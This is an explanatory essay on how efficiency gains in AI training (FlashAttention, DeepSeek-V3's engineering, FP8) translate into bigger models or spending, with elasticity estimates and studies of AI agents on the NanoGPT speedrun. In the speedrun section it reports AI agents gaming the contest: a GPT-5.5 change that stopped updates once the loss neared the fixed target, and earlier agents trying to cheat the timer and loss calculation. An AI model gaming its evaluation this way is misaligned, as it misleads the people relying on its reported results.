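The paper's most striking claim is about Path-X, a task that no Transformer had managed. Path-X comes from *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests with long inputs. In another of the tests, Pathfinder, a model receives a picture of dashed lines, one pixel at a time, and has to decide whether a path connects two marked points. Path-X is the same task with pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 tokens. *Long Range Arena* tried eleven models on Path-X, and none did better than guessing.

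FlashAttention reached 61.4% accuracy on Path-X, where guessing gives 50%. Dao and colleagues credit the longer input alone, but their training method seems to have contributed too. They report that they first trained the model on 64-by-64-pixel images and then moved it to the larger ones, whereas Tay and colleagues had ruled out pretraining. An extra round of training on the larger images added about four points.

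Memory can't have been the only obstacle either. Several of the models that failed in 2020 used approximations of attention that need far less memory than the standard version. One of them, Performer, used 1.06 GB on inputs of about 4,000 tokens, where the standard Transformer used 9.48 GB. It scored 77% on the small version of the task but learned nothing from Path-X. More efficient attention probably made the staged training practical, but the staging itself changed what the model learned from.

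Exact FlashAttention did no better than chance on Path-256, whose images have 65,536 pixels. Block-sparse FlashAttention reached 63.1%, but it computes a different function because it skips most blocks of the table according to a fixed pattern and so ignores most pairs of tokens. In the benchmark at that length, a forward and backward pass took 7.5 seconds with the exact kernel and 0.05 seconds with the block-sparse one. Both used the same memory, so the limit was time. The Path-256 result therefore comes from a behavior-altering improvement. It is also less impressive than it looks, because the paths are relatively short for the size of the images.

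The exact FlashAttention kernel computed the same function as the old kernel at every length, but it changed which lengths were worth training on. A test comparing the two kernels on 1,024 tokens would have correctly accepted FlashAttention, but it would not have shown that the next GPT-2 would be trained on 4,096 tokens at a time.

### Were longer inputs possible before?

Longer inputs were possible without FlashAttention, but they took more time and memory. In the paper's benchmark, the standard implementation took 50 milliseconds and 17 GB to process 4,096 tokens, while FlashAttention took 30 milliseconds and 0.8 GB. A developer could also have made room for longer inputs by putting fewer texts in each batch or dividing the work among more chips.

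Rabe and Staats had worked with much longer inputs. Their algorithm computes the same function as standard attention, and they ran a single head on about a million tokens on one of Google's TPU chips. The forward pass took 45 seconds, and the calculation with gradients took 85. The algorithm removed the memory limit, but on inputs short enough to compare, training-style calculations ran 30 to 35% slower than with the standard method, partly because of recomputation. FlashAttention also avoided trips to main memory, so it reduced both the memory and the time needed for exact attention on long inputs.

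This objection rules out the claim that FlashAttention made long inputs possible, but the argument about efficiency doesn't depend on that claim. It requires only a lower cost per run and a developer who spends some of the savings on a different model, and the GPT-2 experiment has both. The objection is stronger against the idea that this particular kernel was decisive. Rabe and Staats acknowledge that another team had described the delayed division in 2019, so someone else might well have written a similar kernel before long.

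### Exact and sparse attention since 2022

FlashAttention soon became standard. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) calls FlashAttention's second version indispensable for training and running models with long inputs. The update rule also works when the blocks are on different chips, and *ATTENTION2D* (2025) uses this to split the attention calculation for one input across several processors.

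Later versions used less exact arithmetic to gain speed. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) nearly doubled the speed of its matrix multiplications by using 8-bit numbers, which introduce larger rounding errors that need careful handling. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the fourth version replaces the chip's exponential function with a polynomial approximation, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply matrices faster than they compute exponentials. These kernels still include every pair of tokens. The remaining gains are also smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports 7.3% more throughput than the fourth version on its own set of benchmarks.

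For very long inputs, the Chinese company DeepSeek turned to sparse attention, which computes a different function from full attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small "indexer" that uses little compute to score all earlier tokens, after which full attention is applied only to the $k$ highest-scoring ones. According to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), the main calculation then grows with $Nk$ instead of $N^2$. DeepSeek introduced the method by training an existing model further, whereas an exact kernel can replace the old one without retraining. The indexer leaves nothing out when there are $k$ tokens or fewer, so a verifier that tried only short inputs could mistake sparse attention for exact attention.

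*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further by compressing the stored keys and values of several tokens into one entry before selecting among the entries. The report credits this design with making inputs of a million tokens "feasible in practice". This is the clearest recent statement that more efficient attention lets a model read longer inputs, and it concerns an improvement that alters the model's behavior.

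Developers have also tried sparse attention in reinforcement learning, where a model has to write long chains of reasoning before it can learn from them. *Sparrow* (2026) found that sparse attention can greatly reduce the compute needed to write these chains. But if the model writes with sparse attention and learns with full attention, the two versions can differ enough to destabilize training. *Sparrow* had to reduce this difference before the compute savings were usable.

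More efficient attention also doesn't increase the supply of long documents. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that training at a given length requires documents of that length, which become scarcer as the length increases. Its method trains on inputs of about 32,000 tokens and relies on the model to handle longer ones afterwards.

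## DeepSeek-V3 and where saved computation goes

Dao and colleagues used part of their saving for longer inputs, but their model was small. The Chinese company DeepSeek has described its savings on a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that training cost about 5.6 million dollars, assuming that a chip rents for two dollars an hour. Training took 2.79 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and the main stage took less than two months.

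DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. If $N$ counts only the active parameters, the formula $C \approx 6ND$ gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, between five and six times Chinchilla's total.

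### Hiding communication behind computation

The experts sit on different chips, so a token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the calculation. Chips that alternated between sending and calculating would calculate only about half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs a piece of the forward pass with a piece of the backward pass, so the chips can calculate for one while they send data for the other. If all the communication overlaps with calculation, a two-hour job takes about one hour. The saving over other training software was probably smaller, since other methods also overlap some communication with calculation.

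DualPipe also reduces a second kind of waiting. DeepSeek splits the model's layers into 16 stages on different chips, which work like an assembly line. Chips at the far end have nothing to do until the first batch reaches them, and engineers call this idle time a bubble. Suppose a forward step takes one unit of time and a backward step takes two, half of which goes into computing the weight adjustments. By the report's formulas, an older schedule called 1F1B leaves a bubble of $(16-1)(1+2) = 45$ units, and a better one called ZB1P leaves 15. DualPipe feeds batches in from both ends of the line, and its bubble is

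$$\left(\frac{16}{2}-1\right)(T + 2 - 3),$$

where $T$ is the time for a forward and a backward step run together. If running them together saves nothing, $T$ is 3 and the bubble is 14 units, barely better than ZB1P. If the overlap cuts $T$ to 2.5, the bubble falls to 10.5. The method costs some memory, because it keeps two copies of the parameters.

These changes affect when the chips do each piece of work but not what they compute, so they preserve behavior up to rounding. Like FlashAttention, DeepSeek-V3 also saves memory by recomputing some intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them, which likewise preserves behavior up to rounding.

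### Eight-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek also did most of the model's matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit number format that can represent at most 256 values. In theory, this doubles their speed compared with BF16, the usual 16-bit format.

Before converting numbers to FP8, a program scales them so that the largest fits the format's range. If one value is extreme, this scaling pushes the others toward zero, where many of them round to the same number. DeepSeek scales small groups of numbers separately, so an extreme value affects only its own group. A group is 128 numbers for the values that pass through the network and a 128-by-128 block for the parameters.

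Adding up the products also introduced errors, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it multiplies 8-bit matrices. In a test on sums of 4,096 products, the errors reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moves the partial total into a 32-bit format after every 128 products. The company also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and the attention step, in higher precision.

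DeepSeek tested 8-bit arithmetic on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic, a difference the company considers well within the normal randomness of training. DeepSeek trained V3 itself on almost fifteen times as much text as it used for each test.

Even an error of 0.25% could outweigh some of the efficiency gains described so far. On a loss of about 2, close to Chinchilla's, it comes to 0.005, whereas the 1% cut in Gemini's training time was worth a reduction of less than 0.0004 for a model of Chinchilla's size. By the Chinchilla formula, a developer would need 15 to 20% more compute to offset an increase of 0.005. Eight-bit arithmetic can plausibly save more than that, so it may be worth using even if the error always reaches 0.25% and always raises the loss.

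FP8 training counts as behavior-preserving only if the tolerance applies to the training loss over the whole run. A verifier that compares individual multiplications under a tight tolerance would reject it.

### Changes to the model itself

Other savings changed what the model computes. Of these, expert routing saves the most arithmetic. A model that used all 671 billion parameters on every token would need 18 times as many operations, though it would presumably also be better.

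Routing is efficient only if the experts are about equally busy, because the other chips have to wait for the busiest chip. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bonus that counts when the router chooses experts but not when it weighs their outputs. After each training step, the program lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bonuses affect which experts handle a token, so they also change the model's behavior.

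DeepSeek-V3 also changes the attention step by compressing each token's keys and values into a short list of numbers, which reduces the memory needed to generate text. DeepSeek reports performance comparable to ordinary attention, but the two methods compute different functions.

The design of DeepSeek-V3's router is hard to separate from the communication code. The links between DeepSeek's machines carry 50 gigabytes per second, while those inside a machine carry 160. DeepSeek therefore limits the router to sending each token to at most four machines, which can rule out experts it would otherwise have chosen. The communication code also widened the choice of designs. According to DeepSeek's report, the model could use up to 13 experts per token instead of 8 without increasing communication overhead.

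This mixture makes DeepSeek-V3's headline efficiency easy to misread. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, wrote in early 2025 that V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. If compute means the number of operations, overlapping communication with computation and using 8-bit arithmetic contributed nothing to that figure, because they speed up operations without reducing their number. The reduction must have come from the model's design, data and training methods. All of these savings contributed to the low cost in dollars.

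DeepSeek is more explicit than Google about what it did with its efficiency gains. It writes that its work on communication lowered training costs and let it "further scale up the model size without additional overhead", so by its own account it put the gain into a bigger model. Much of that gain came from changes that preserved the model's behavior. The company does not say how large a model it would have trained otherwise.

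### Jevons and the threshold for rising demand

R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had built on V3, became popular in early 2025. According to Epoch AI, many commentators responded by predicting that AI companies would need fewer high-performance chips because they could now do more with less. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied by citing the Jevons paradox. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) traces the idea to the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that Britain's industries burned more coal as they learned to use it more efficiently.

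Whether total use rises or falls depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is the same at every price, the quantity bought and the total spending are

$$Q = k\,p^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad pQ = k\,p^{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $p$ is the price and $k$ is a constant. When $\varepsilon$ is above one, the exponent $1-\varepsilon$ is negative, so spending rises as the price falls. When $\varepsilon$ is below one, spending falls.

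Suppose customers buy 100 units of AI work at 10 dollars each, for a total of 1,000 dollars. Better code then halves both the compute and the price per unit.

- With an elasticity of 0.5, purchases rise to 141 units and spending falls to 707 dollars. Each unit needs half as much compute as before, so total compute falls by 29%.
- With an elasticity of 1.5, purchases rise to 283 units and spending rises to 1,414 dollars. Total compute rises by 41%, which is the Jevons paradox.

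The first case also has a rebound effect. If customers had still bought 100 units, compute would have fallen by 50% instead of 29%, so their extra purchases used up about two fifths of the saved compute. The early-2025 dispute was about whether total compute would rise, but the argument about what developers build requires only a partial rebound.

### Epoch AI's case for rising spending

Epoch AI expected efficiency to raise spending on AI compute, but it did not think the Jevons paradox proved this. Economists dispute whether the paradox applies to modern energy markets, and most studies find that more efficient energy use lowers total consumption. More efficient water use has often increased consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money. Epoch concluded that settling the question required data about AI.

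Epoch's data show that the compute needed to reach a given level of pre-training performance has shrunk by a factor of about three each year. Over the same era, spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold. Epoch gives two reasons why greater efficiency might lead to more spending. One is the performance effect, which makes a large training run a better investment. The other is what it calls the substitution effect, in which businesses use AI in place of other things they pay for, especially human labor, as AI gets cheaper.

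Epoch thought DeepSeek's innovations would strongly affect performance because they should still help at the largest scales. It named compressed attention, load balancing and experts shared by all tokens, all of which change the model. DeepSeek similarly claims that overlapping communication with computation should keep working in larger models as long as the ratio between the two stays constant.

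The history of computing partly supports Epoch's argument. The economist William Nordhaus found that the cost of computation, adjusted for inflation, fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. For most of that time, spending on computers grew faster than the economy, rising from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. The share shrank after the dot-com boom ended, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch suggests that the market was saturated, since someone who already has a smartphone gains little from a second one.

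The same could happen to AI. Epoch writes that once nearly everyone has a good enough chatbot, halving the compute needed to run it would mainly reduce total computation. Epoch's forecast of rising spending therefore depends on AI becoming able to do much more human work. US wages and other labor compensation are about 60% of GDP, while spending on all computing hardware is about 0.6%, so that spending would have room to grow a hundredfold.

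This means that the forecast depends on further progress in AI, as Epoch acknowledges, and that the elasticity can change over time. A laboratory might reinvest every saving while its models are improving quickly, then cut its costs when they stop improving.

### Measured elasticities

The best available measurements come from the market for running trained models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open-source model there at different prices.

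A simple comparison across models on the same day gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models tend to be more expensive and more popular. Comparing prices within each model raised the estimate to 1.08. The preferred method also adjusted for lasting differences between the companies selling a model, and gave 1.11. Its standard error of 0.22 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be on either side of the threshold.

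Demirer and colleagues nevertheless read their results as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. When one company cuts its price, some of its new sales come from competitors that offer the same model. If every company cut its price together, buyers would have no cheaper seller to switch to, and total sales would rise by much less. Some of the switching may not reflect buyers' choices, since OpenRouter's software can pick a seller automatically, based partly on price.

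A recent round of discounts shows how large this difference can be. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 60% and GPT-5.6 Luna by 90% for most of a promotion. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold, while use of Sol, whose price did not change, rose by only about 10%.

Excluding the first three days, when the discounts were smaller, spending on Terra rose to about $0.4 \times 5.6 \approx 2.2$ times its earlier level, and spending on Luna to about $0.1 \times 13.8 \approx 1.4$ times. The implied elasticities are roughly 1.9 and 1.1. But about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies. Most competitors' token counts still rose slightly, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra use was new. OpenRouter earns a fee on purchases, so it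 has some interest in showing that discounts work.

Another study based on OpenRouter's data, *State of AI* (2026), calls demand inelastic overall but finds some evidence of a Jevons effect for very cheap models, which people began to use for many more tasks.

None of these studies measures how a laboratory's demand for training compute responds to its cost, but that demand may well be more elastic than its customers' demand for tokens. A customer who summarizes documents may not have more of them to summarize when tokens get cheaper. A laboratory can nearly always find a use for a larger run or another experiment.

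Demirer and colleagues also do not settle how prices affect demand in the long run. Firms take time to find uses for language models, so a price cut today may raise demand a year later. In about two years, the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000. Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly stable during 2025, because they used much of the saving to move to better models.

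Prices in 2026 followed a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) claims that Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. Prices for the best models fell much more slowly. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 80% as much as GPT-6 Astra.

### Why rising spending doesn't settle it

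Spending has kept rising since DeepSeek-V3. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Demirer and colleagues, estimates that businesses' spending on access to models more than doubled in the first half of 2025, reaching $8.4 billion after starting the year at $3.5 billion. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

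People who predicted an immediate collapse in demand were wrong. But it doesn't follow that efficiency caused the growth, because demand for AI could have risen for other reasons, such as the arrival of new products. Suppose the price halves while spending grows to 2.8 times its old level. One explanation is an elasticity of 1.5 together with a doubling of demand from other causes:

$$2 \times 2^{0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

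Another is an elasticity of 0.5 together with a fourfold rise in demand from other causes:

$$4 \times 2^{-0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

In the first case, the price cut raised spending by 41%. In the second, spending would have quadrupled without the price cut, which kept it 29% below that level. Someone who sees only prices and total spending can't tell the two cases apart.

Higher spending can also cause efficiency gains, because a company with more compute can run more experiments, and some of them lead to better algorithms or faster code. The two trends contradict only the idea that efficiency gains always outweigh the factors that drive spending up, so Epoch claimed too much when it wrote that they "directly contradict" the idea that algorithmic progress lowers spending.

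Better evidence would come from a change in efficiency unrelated to demand, such as a bug fix that sped up training at one laboratory but not at its competitors. Researchers could then compare what the laboratories trained next. Without such a comparison, statements from developers such as DeepSeek are more informative than industry totals, because they at least connect a particular saving to a particular decision.

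### GPT-5 and the compute spent on experiments

A more efficient method doesn't always lead to a larger training run. OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each new numbered generation of GPT. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year.

Epoch's explanation is based on the two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers improve the model, for example by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Developers had usually used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made post-training far more productive. By Epoch's rough estimate, a developer could now get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example,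 a model that had needed $200 million worth of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have used the difference to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiments and post-training data to do this well, and was under pressure from competitors. OpenAI instead released a smaller model that beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. Epoch expected this to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

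This efficiency gain altered behavior, but any saving leaves a developer to decide where to use the compute it frees. A developer may be short of data or time instead of chips, and then cheaper compute won't make its final run larger. OpenAI's total use of compute did not fall, however. Epoch thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch's spending figures are uncertain because they rely on press reports and an assumption about how OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over several years.

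Experiments take up a large share of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports implying that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. DeepSeek's figure of 5.6 million dollars is likewise the cost of the final run alone, and excludes its earlier research and test runs.

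Some savings go to users instead. In July 2026, OpenAI cut Luna's list price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and said it was passing on efficiency gains. GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the kernels that serve the model, which helped lower serving costs by 20%, and had run experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together, these gains would reduce costs by about 30%, so the 80% cut must also reflect other improvements, a smaller profit margin, or both. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points out that cheaper Chinese models had put pressure on OpenAI to justify its prices.

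The value of a small speed-up depends on how much a laboratory spends on experiments. If a kernel had cut the cost of all of OpenAI's research and training compute by 1% in 2024, it would have saved about $50 million, of which only about $2 million would have come from a final training run costing $200 million. The $50 million would pay for about nine training runs at DeepSeek-V3's reported cost. For a laboratory that divides its compute this way, faster code may matter mainly because it lets researchers test more ideas before they decide what to train.

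## The NanoGPT speedrun: what AI agents speed up and how far it can go

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. Contestants test their ideas on very cheap training runs. Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) hosts the rules, code and records. The best time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 90 seconds in March 2026. Four of the later records were set with help from AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and choose what to try next.

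### The rules and the record

Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model on FineWeb, a collection of web text, until its average loss on held-out text is at most 3.28. A loss of 3.28 is equivalent to guessing among about 27 equally likely tokens. The target comes from the programmer Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters.

The rules forbid changes to the stream of text and the use of a few slow compiler settings. Otherwise, Jordan writes, "anything and everything is fair game". Because two runs of the same code end at slightly different losses, entrants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target.

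The record fell below three minutes in January 2025 and hardly changed until July. It then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months, as one contributor describes in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by March 2026. The last took about 1 minute 26 seconds, 31 times as fast as the first.

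### Faster execution and changed learning

Some records came from running the same training faster, and others from changing how the model learns.

| Change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New optimizer, Muon | 31.4 | 24.9 | Changed learning |
| Muon's extra work divided among the chips | 15.2 | 13.1 | Faster execution |
| Newer version of PyTorch, the training software | 13.1 | 12.0 | Faster execution |
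| Skip connections and a doubled learning rate | 7.8 | 7.2 | Changed learning |
| New attention library, with inputs of 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024 | 7.2 | 5.0 | Both |

Skip connections carry the output of an early layer directly to a later one. Adding them changed the model's architecture, so the result was a different model with the same loss. The record's 8% gain also includes the effect of doubling the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters.

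An easy code change can still alter the model's behavior. METR describes the switch to the new attention library as essentially a migration, but the entrant lengthened the inputs at the same time.

The amount of training text gives a rough idea of how much each kind of improvement contributed. The 45-minute run used 10 billion tokens, while the three-minute record of early 2025 used 0.73 billion, about a fourteenth as many. Time fell by a factor of 15, so the chips were processing tokens only about 10% faster than at the start. Faster execution can't reduce the number of tokens a model needs, so most of the gain must have come from changes to learning. But this comparison understates the contribution of faster code, which also had to offset changes to learning that made each step slower.

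The contributor's estimates for the three months in 2025 are consistent with this. The changes listed under machine learning save about 19 seconds in total, and those under engineering save about 9. One of the machine-learning changes updates two large groups of parameters only every second step. This saves time because the chips exchange less data, but it also changes how the model learns.

Both kinds of speedup can pass the final-loss test. A faster kernel lets training reach about the same loss as before in less time, and a better optimizer lets it reach 3.28 in fewer steps. Either way, the entrant submits a shorter time and a loss that meets the target. To tell the two kinds apart, the organizers would have to run the old and new programs with the same parameters on the same text and compare their outputs.

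### How Muon changes learning

The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter, and an optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into adjustments to the parameters. Adam, a widely used optimizer, scales each parameter's adjustment separately, while Muon computes the adjustment for a whole matrix of parameters at once.

Any gradient matrix can be written as $G = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and $\Sigma$ holds the gradient's strength along each. If a few strengths are much larger than the rest, an adjustment proportional to $G$ goes mostly in the corresponding directions. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal, so its adjustment is close to $UV^{\top}$.

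Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds one, and then repeats this update five times:

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^{\top})X + c\,(XX^{\top})^2X,$$

with $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. Each pass turns a strength $\sigma$ into $a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5$. Two directions with strengths of 0.1 and 0.01, for example, end up at about 0.71 and 0.70. The update needs only matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly.

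By Jordan's figures, a model in this contest learns about 1.5 times as much from each token with Muon as with Adam, and Muon adds less than 2% to the running time. Contestants tested Muon on a tiny model, but METR notes that developers have since used it to train frontier-scale models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Some obstacles to finding such ideas remained even though runs were cheap. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, one of whom said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chip time across all their records.

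### METR's expenditure horizon

The four records credited to an AI agent are also credited to a person. Locus and Aster made execution faster, Locus by combining two operations in one kernel and Aster by improving a kernel's use of memory. Station changed how the model learns by changing the learning rate and training on short inputs first. Hiverge made both kinds of change. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but found them similar to recent human contributions. It didn't know how many attempts had failed or how closely people had directed the agents.

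In July 2026, METR published a study with its own agent runs, which avoid some of these problems. AI developers run similar tests, such as Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up training code, but the speedrun has a long public history of human work to compare against.

METR's measure is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. If a human needs $h$ dollars for each 1% gain, and the agent has gained $g(x)$ percent after spending $x$ dollars, the horizon $x^*$ is where the two are equal:

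$$g(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{h}.$$

The measure works only if agents do better on small budgets and humans do better on large ones. Once agents do better at every budget, the two curves no longer cross, so there is no horizon.

To estimate $h$, METR asked the two contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on gains that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussion, then adjusted those estimates upward to match the interviews. It settled on 16 hours per 1%. At 150 dollars an hour, that is 2,400 dollars per 1%, which METR rounded to 2,500.

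The actual time spent per record could be much higher. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours the two contributors reported for the six records.

METR ran six models as agents, starting from the 78th record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to about $10,000 over five days. Experiments accounted for roughly 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR thinks its setup was inefficient.

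The gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were only noise, although all the agents appeared to make progress. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will pick some that were just lucky. When METR repeated the measurements, these two models' gains disappeared, which puts their horizons at zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a final gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a gain of about 1%. Each gain is worth one or two human contributions, whereas METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000.

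The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were good enough to merge into the shared code. Those changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favorite change was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that loads training text, which makes execution faster. Much of Opus 4.8's gain came from giving a larger share of training to long inputs, which changes learning.

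Some of the rejected changes exploited the fixed target. One from GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target. This saved time in the contest, but a developer who wanted the lowest possible loss would have no such target. METR had also moved the timer and the loss calculation to where the agents couldn't alter them, because agents had tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task.

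The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% gain costs 1,000 dollars of human work, the horizons fall to 120 dollars for Opus 4.8 and 160 dollars for GPT-5.5. If it costs 10,000 dollars, they rise to 14,400 and 9,400 dollars. The two models also switch order, so the gains of about 1 to 1.5% are a better guide to what the agents achieved.

### Why a second run finds less

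If an agent can match a human on a 3,000-dollar budget, running it twice still wouldn't match 6,000 dollars of human work. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why by comparing the agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a human but can reach only the lower branches, while the human can reach the whole tree.

Let $\lambda$ be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. Let $x_H$ and $x_A$ be spending on humans and agents, and let $r_H$ and $r_A$ be the rates at which they find improvements. The share left to find is

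$$\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}.$$

Suppose there are 100 equally valuable improvements and the agent can find only 40 of them. If the first run finds 90% of those 40, that is 36 improvements. A second run of the same length finds 90% of the remaining four, or between three and four. The agent won't find the other 60, however many times the developer runs it.

Money should therefore go to the agent first and to humans later. The best time to switch is when another dollar buys as much from either, which happens when

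$$\lambda(r_A-r_H)\,e^{-r_Ax_A} = (1-\lambda)\,r_H.$$

If the agent finds improvements ten times as fast per dollar, the exponential equals one sixth at the switch. By then the agent has found five sixths of the 40 improvements it can reach, or about 33.

A new model can get further than the last one, which allows another burst of progress. Cunningham and Shetty contrast this with standard economic models, in which better AI speeds up research permanently. They still expect overall progress to look fairly smooth, partly because new models arrive often and partly because human discoveries create new opportunities for agents.

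Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. Two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Running each step faster doesn't help in that version, so every gain comes from changing how the model learns. After about 10,000 runs, the better agent needed 2,930 steps, while the human baseline needed 2,990. It built on optimizers that people had published, some of them during the experiment. When Prime Intellect required the agents to use only new ideas, neither improved on the baseline.

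However, agents don't always plateau early. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that there are few tasks that an agent can do, but only at a higher cost than a human. But in METR's study, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving well into the thousands of dollars, though with diminishing returns, since each doubling of their spending brought roughly the same gain.

Newer models have also gone further. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on the step-counting contest. Fable 5 cut the count to 2,726 steps, and Opus 4.8 cut it to 3,018. Fable 5 was at 3,010 steps after its first 24 hours, so most of its final lead over Opus 4.8 came from continued work. METR's horizons therefore probably understate what current agents can do.

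### Tuning a run or changing the algorithm

The maintainer described the agents' changes in METR's study as "mostly fiddling with knobs". *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, August 2026) examined how often agents go beyond this. The researchers gave agents ten research repositories, each with a working training algorithm or another method of producing a model, and asked them to improve it. An agent had four hours on one chip to edit and test the code. The researchers then ran the edited code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scored the resulting model with a test the agent had not seen.

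All ten tasks are scored on one scale. A model that has learned nothing useful scores 0, the repository's original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. Across 290 attempts, the mean was 0.166, and 124 attempts scored below the original algorithm. Opus 5 had the highest average, at 0.250.

Chi and colleagues used a language model to classify the changes in 263 submissions. Of these, 141 kept the learning procedure and changed only things like the run length, the learning rate, or which saved copy of the model to keep. The other 122 changed the loss, the update rule, the data, or the kind of feedback the model learned from, and they scored higher on average, at 0.226 compared with 0.126. On a single task, a score of 0.126 would mean closing about 3% of the gap between the original algorithm and a perfect result, and 0.226 would mean closing about 14%.

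None of the 141 submissions is a behavior-preserving improvement, because a different learning rate or a longer run produces a different model even if the algorithm stays the same. The benchmark therefore compares tuning with deeper changes to learning and can't measure the value of faster execution.

The difference in scores also doesn't show that changing the learning procedure caused better results. Suppose a strong agent always scores 0.25 and a weak one always scores 0.10, whatever they change. The strong agent changes the learning procedure in 80% of its attempts and the weak one in 20%. If both make the same number of attempts, the attempts that change the learning procedure average 0.22 and the rest average 0.13. This gap is close to the one in the benchmark, even though changing the learning procedure has no effect in this example.

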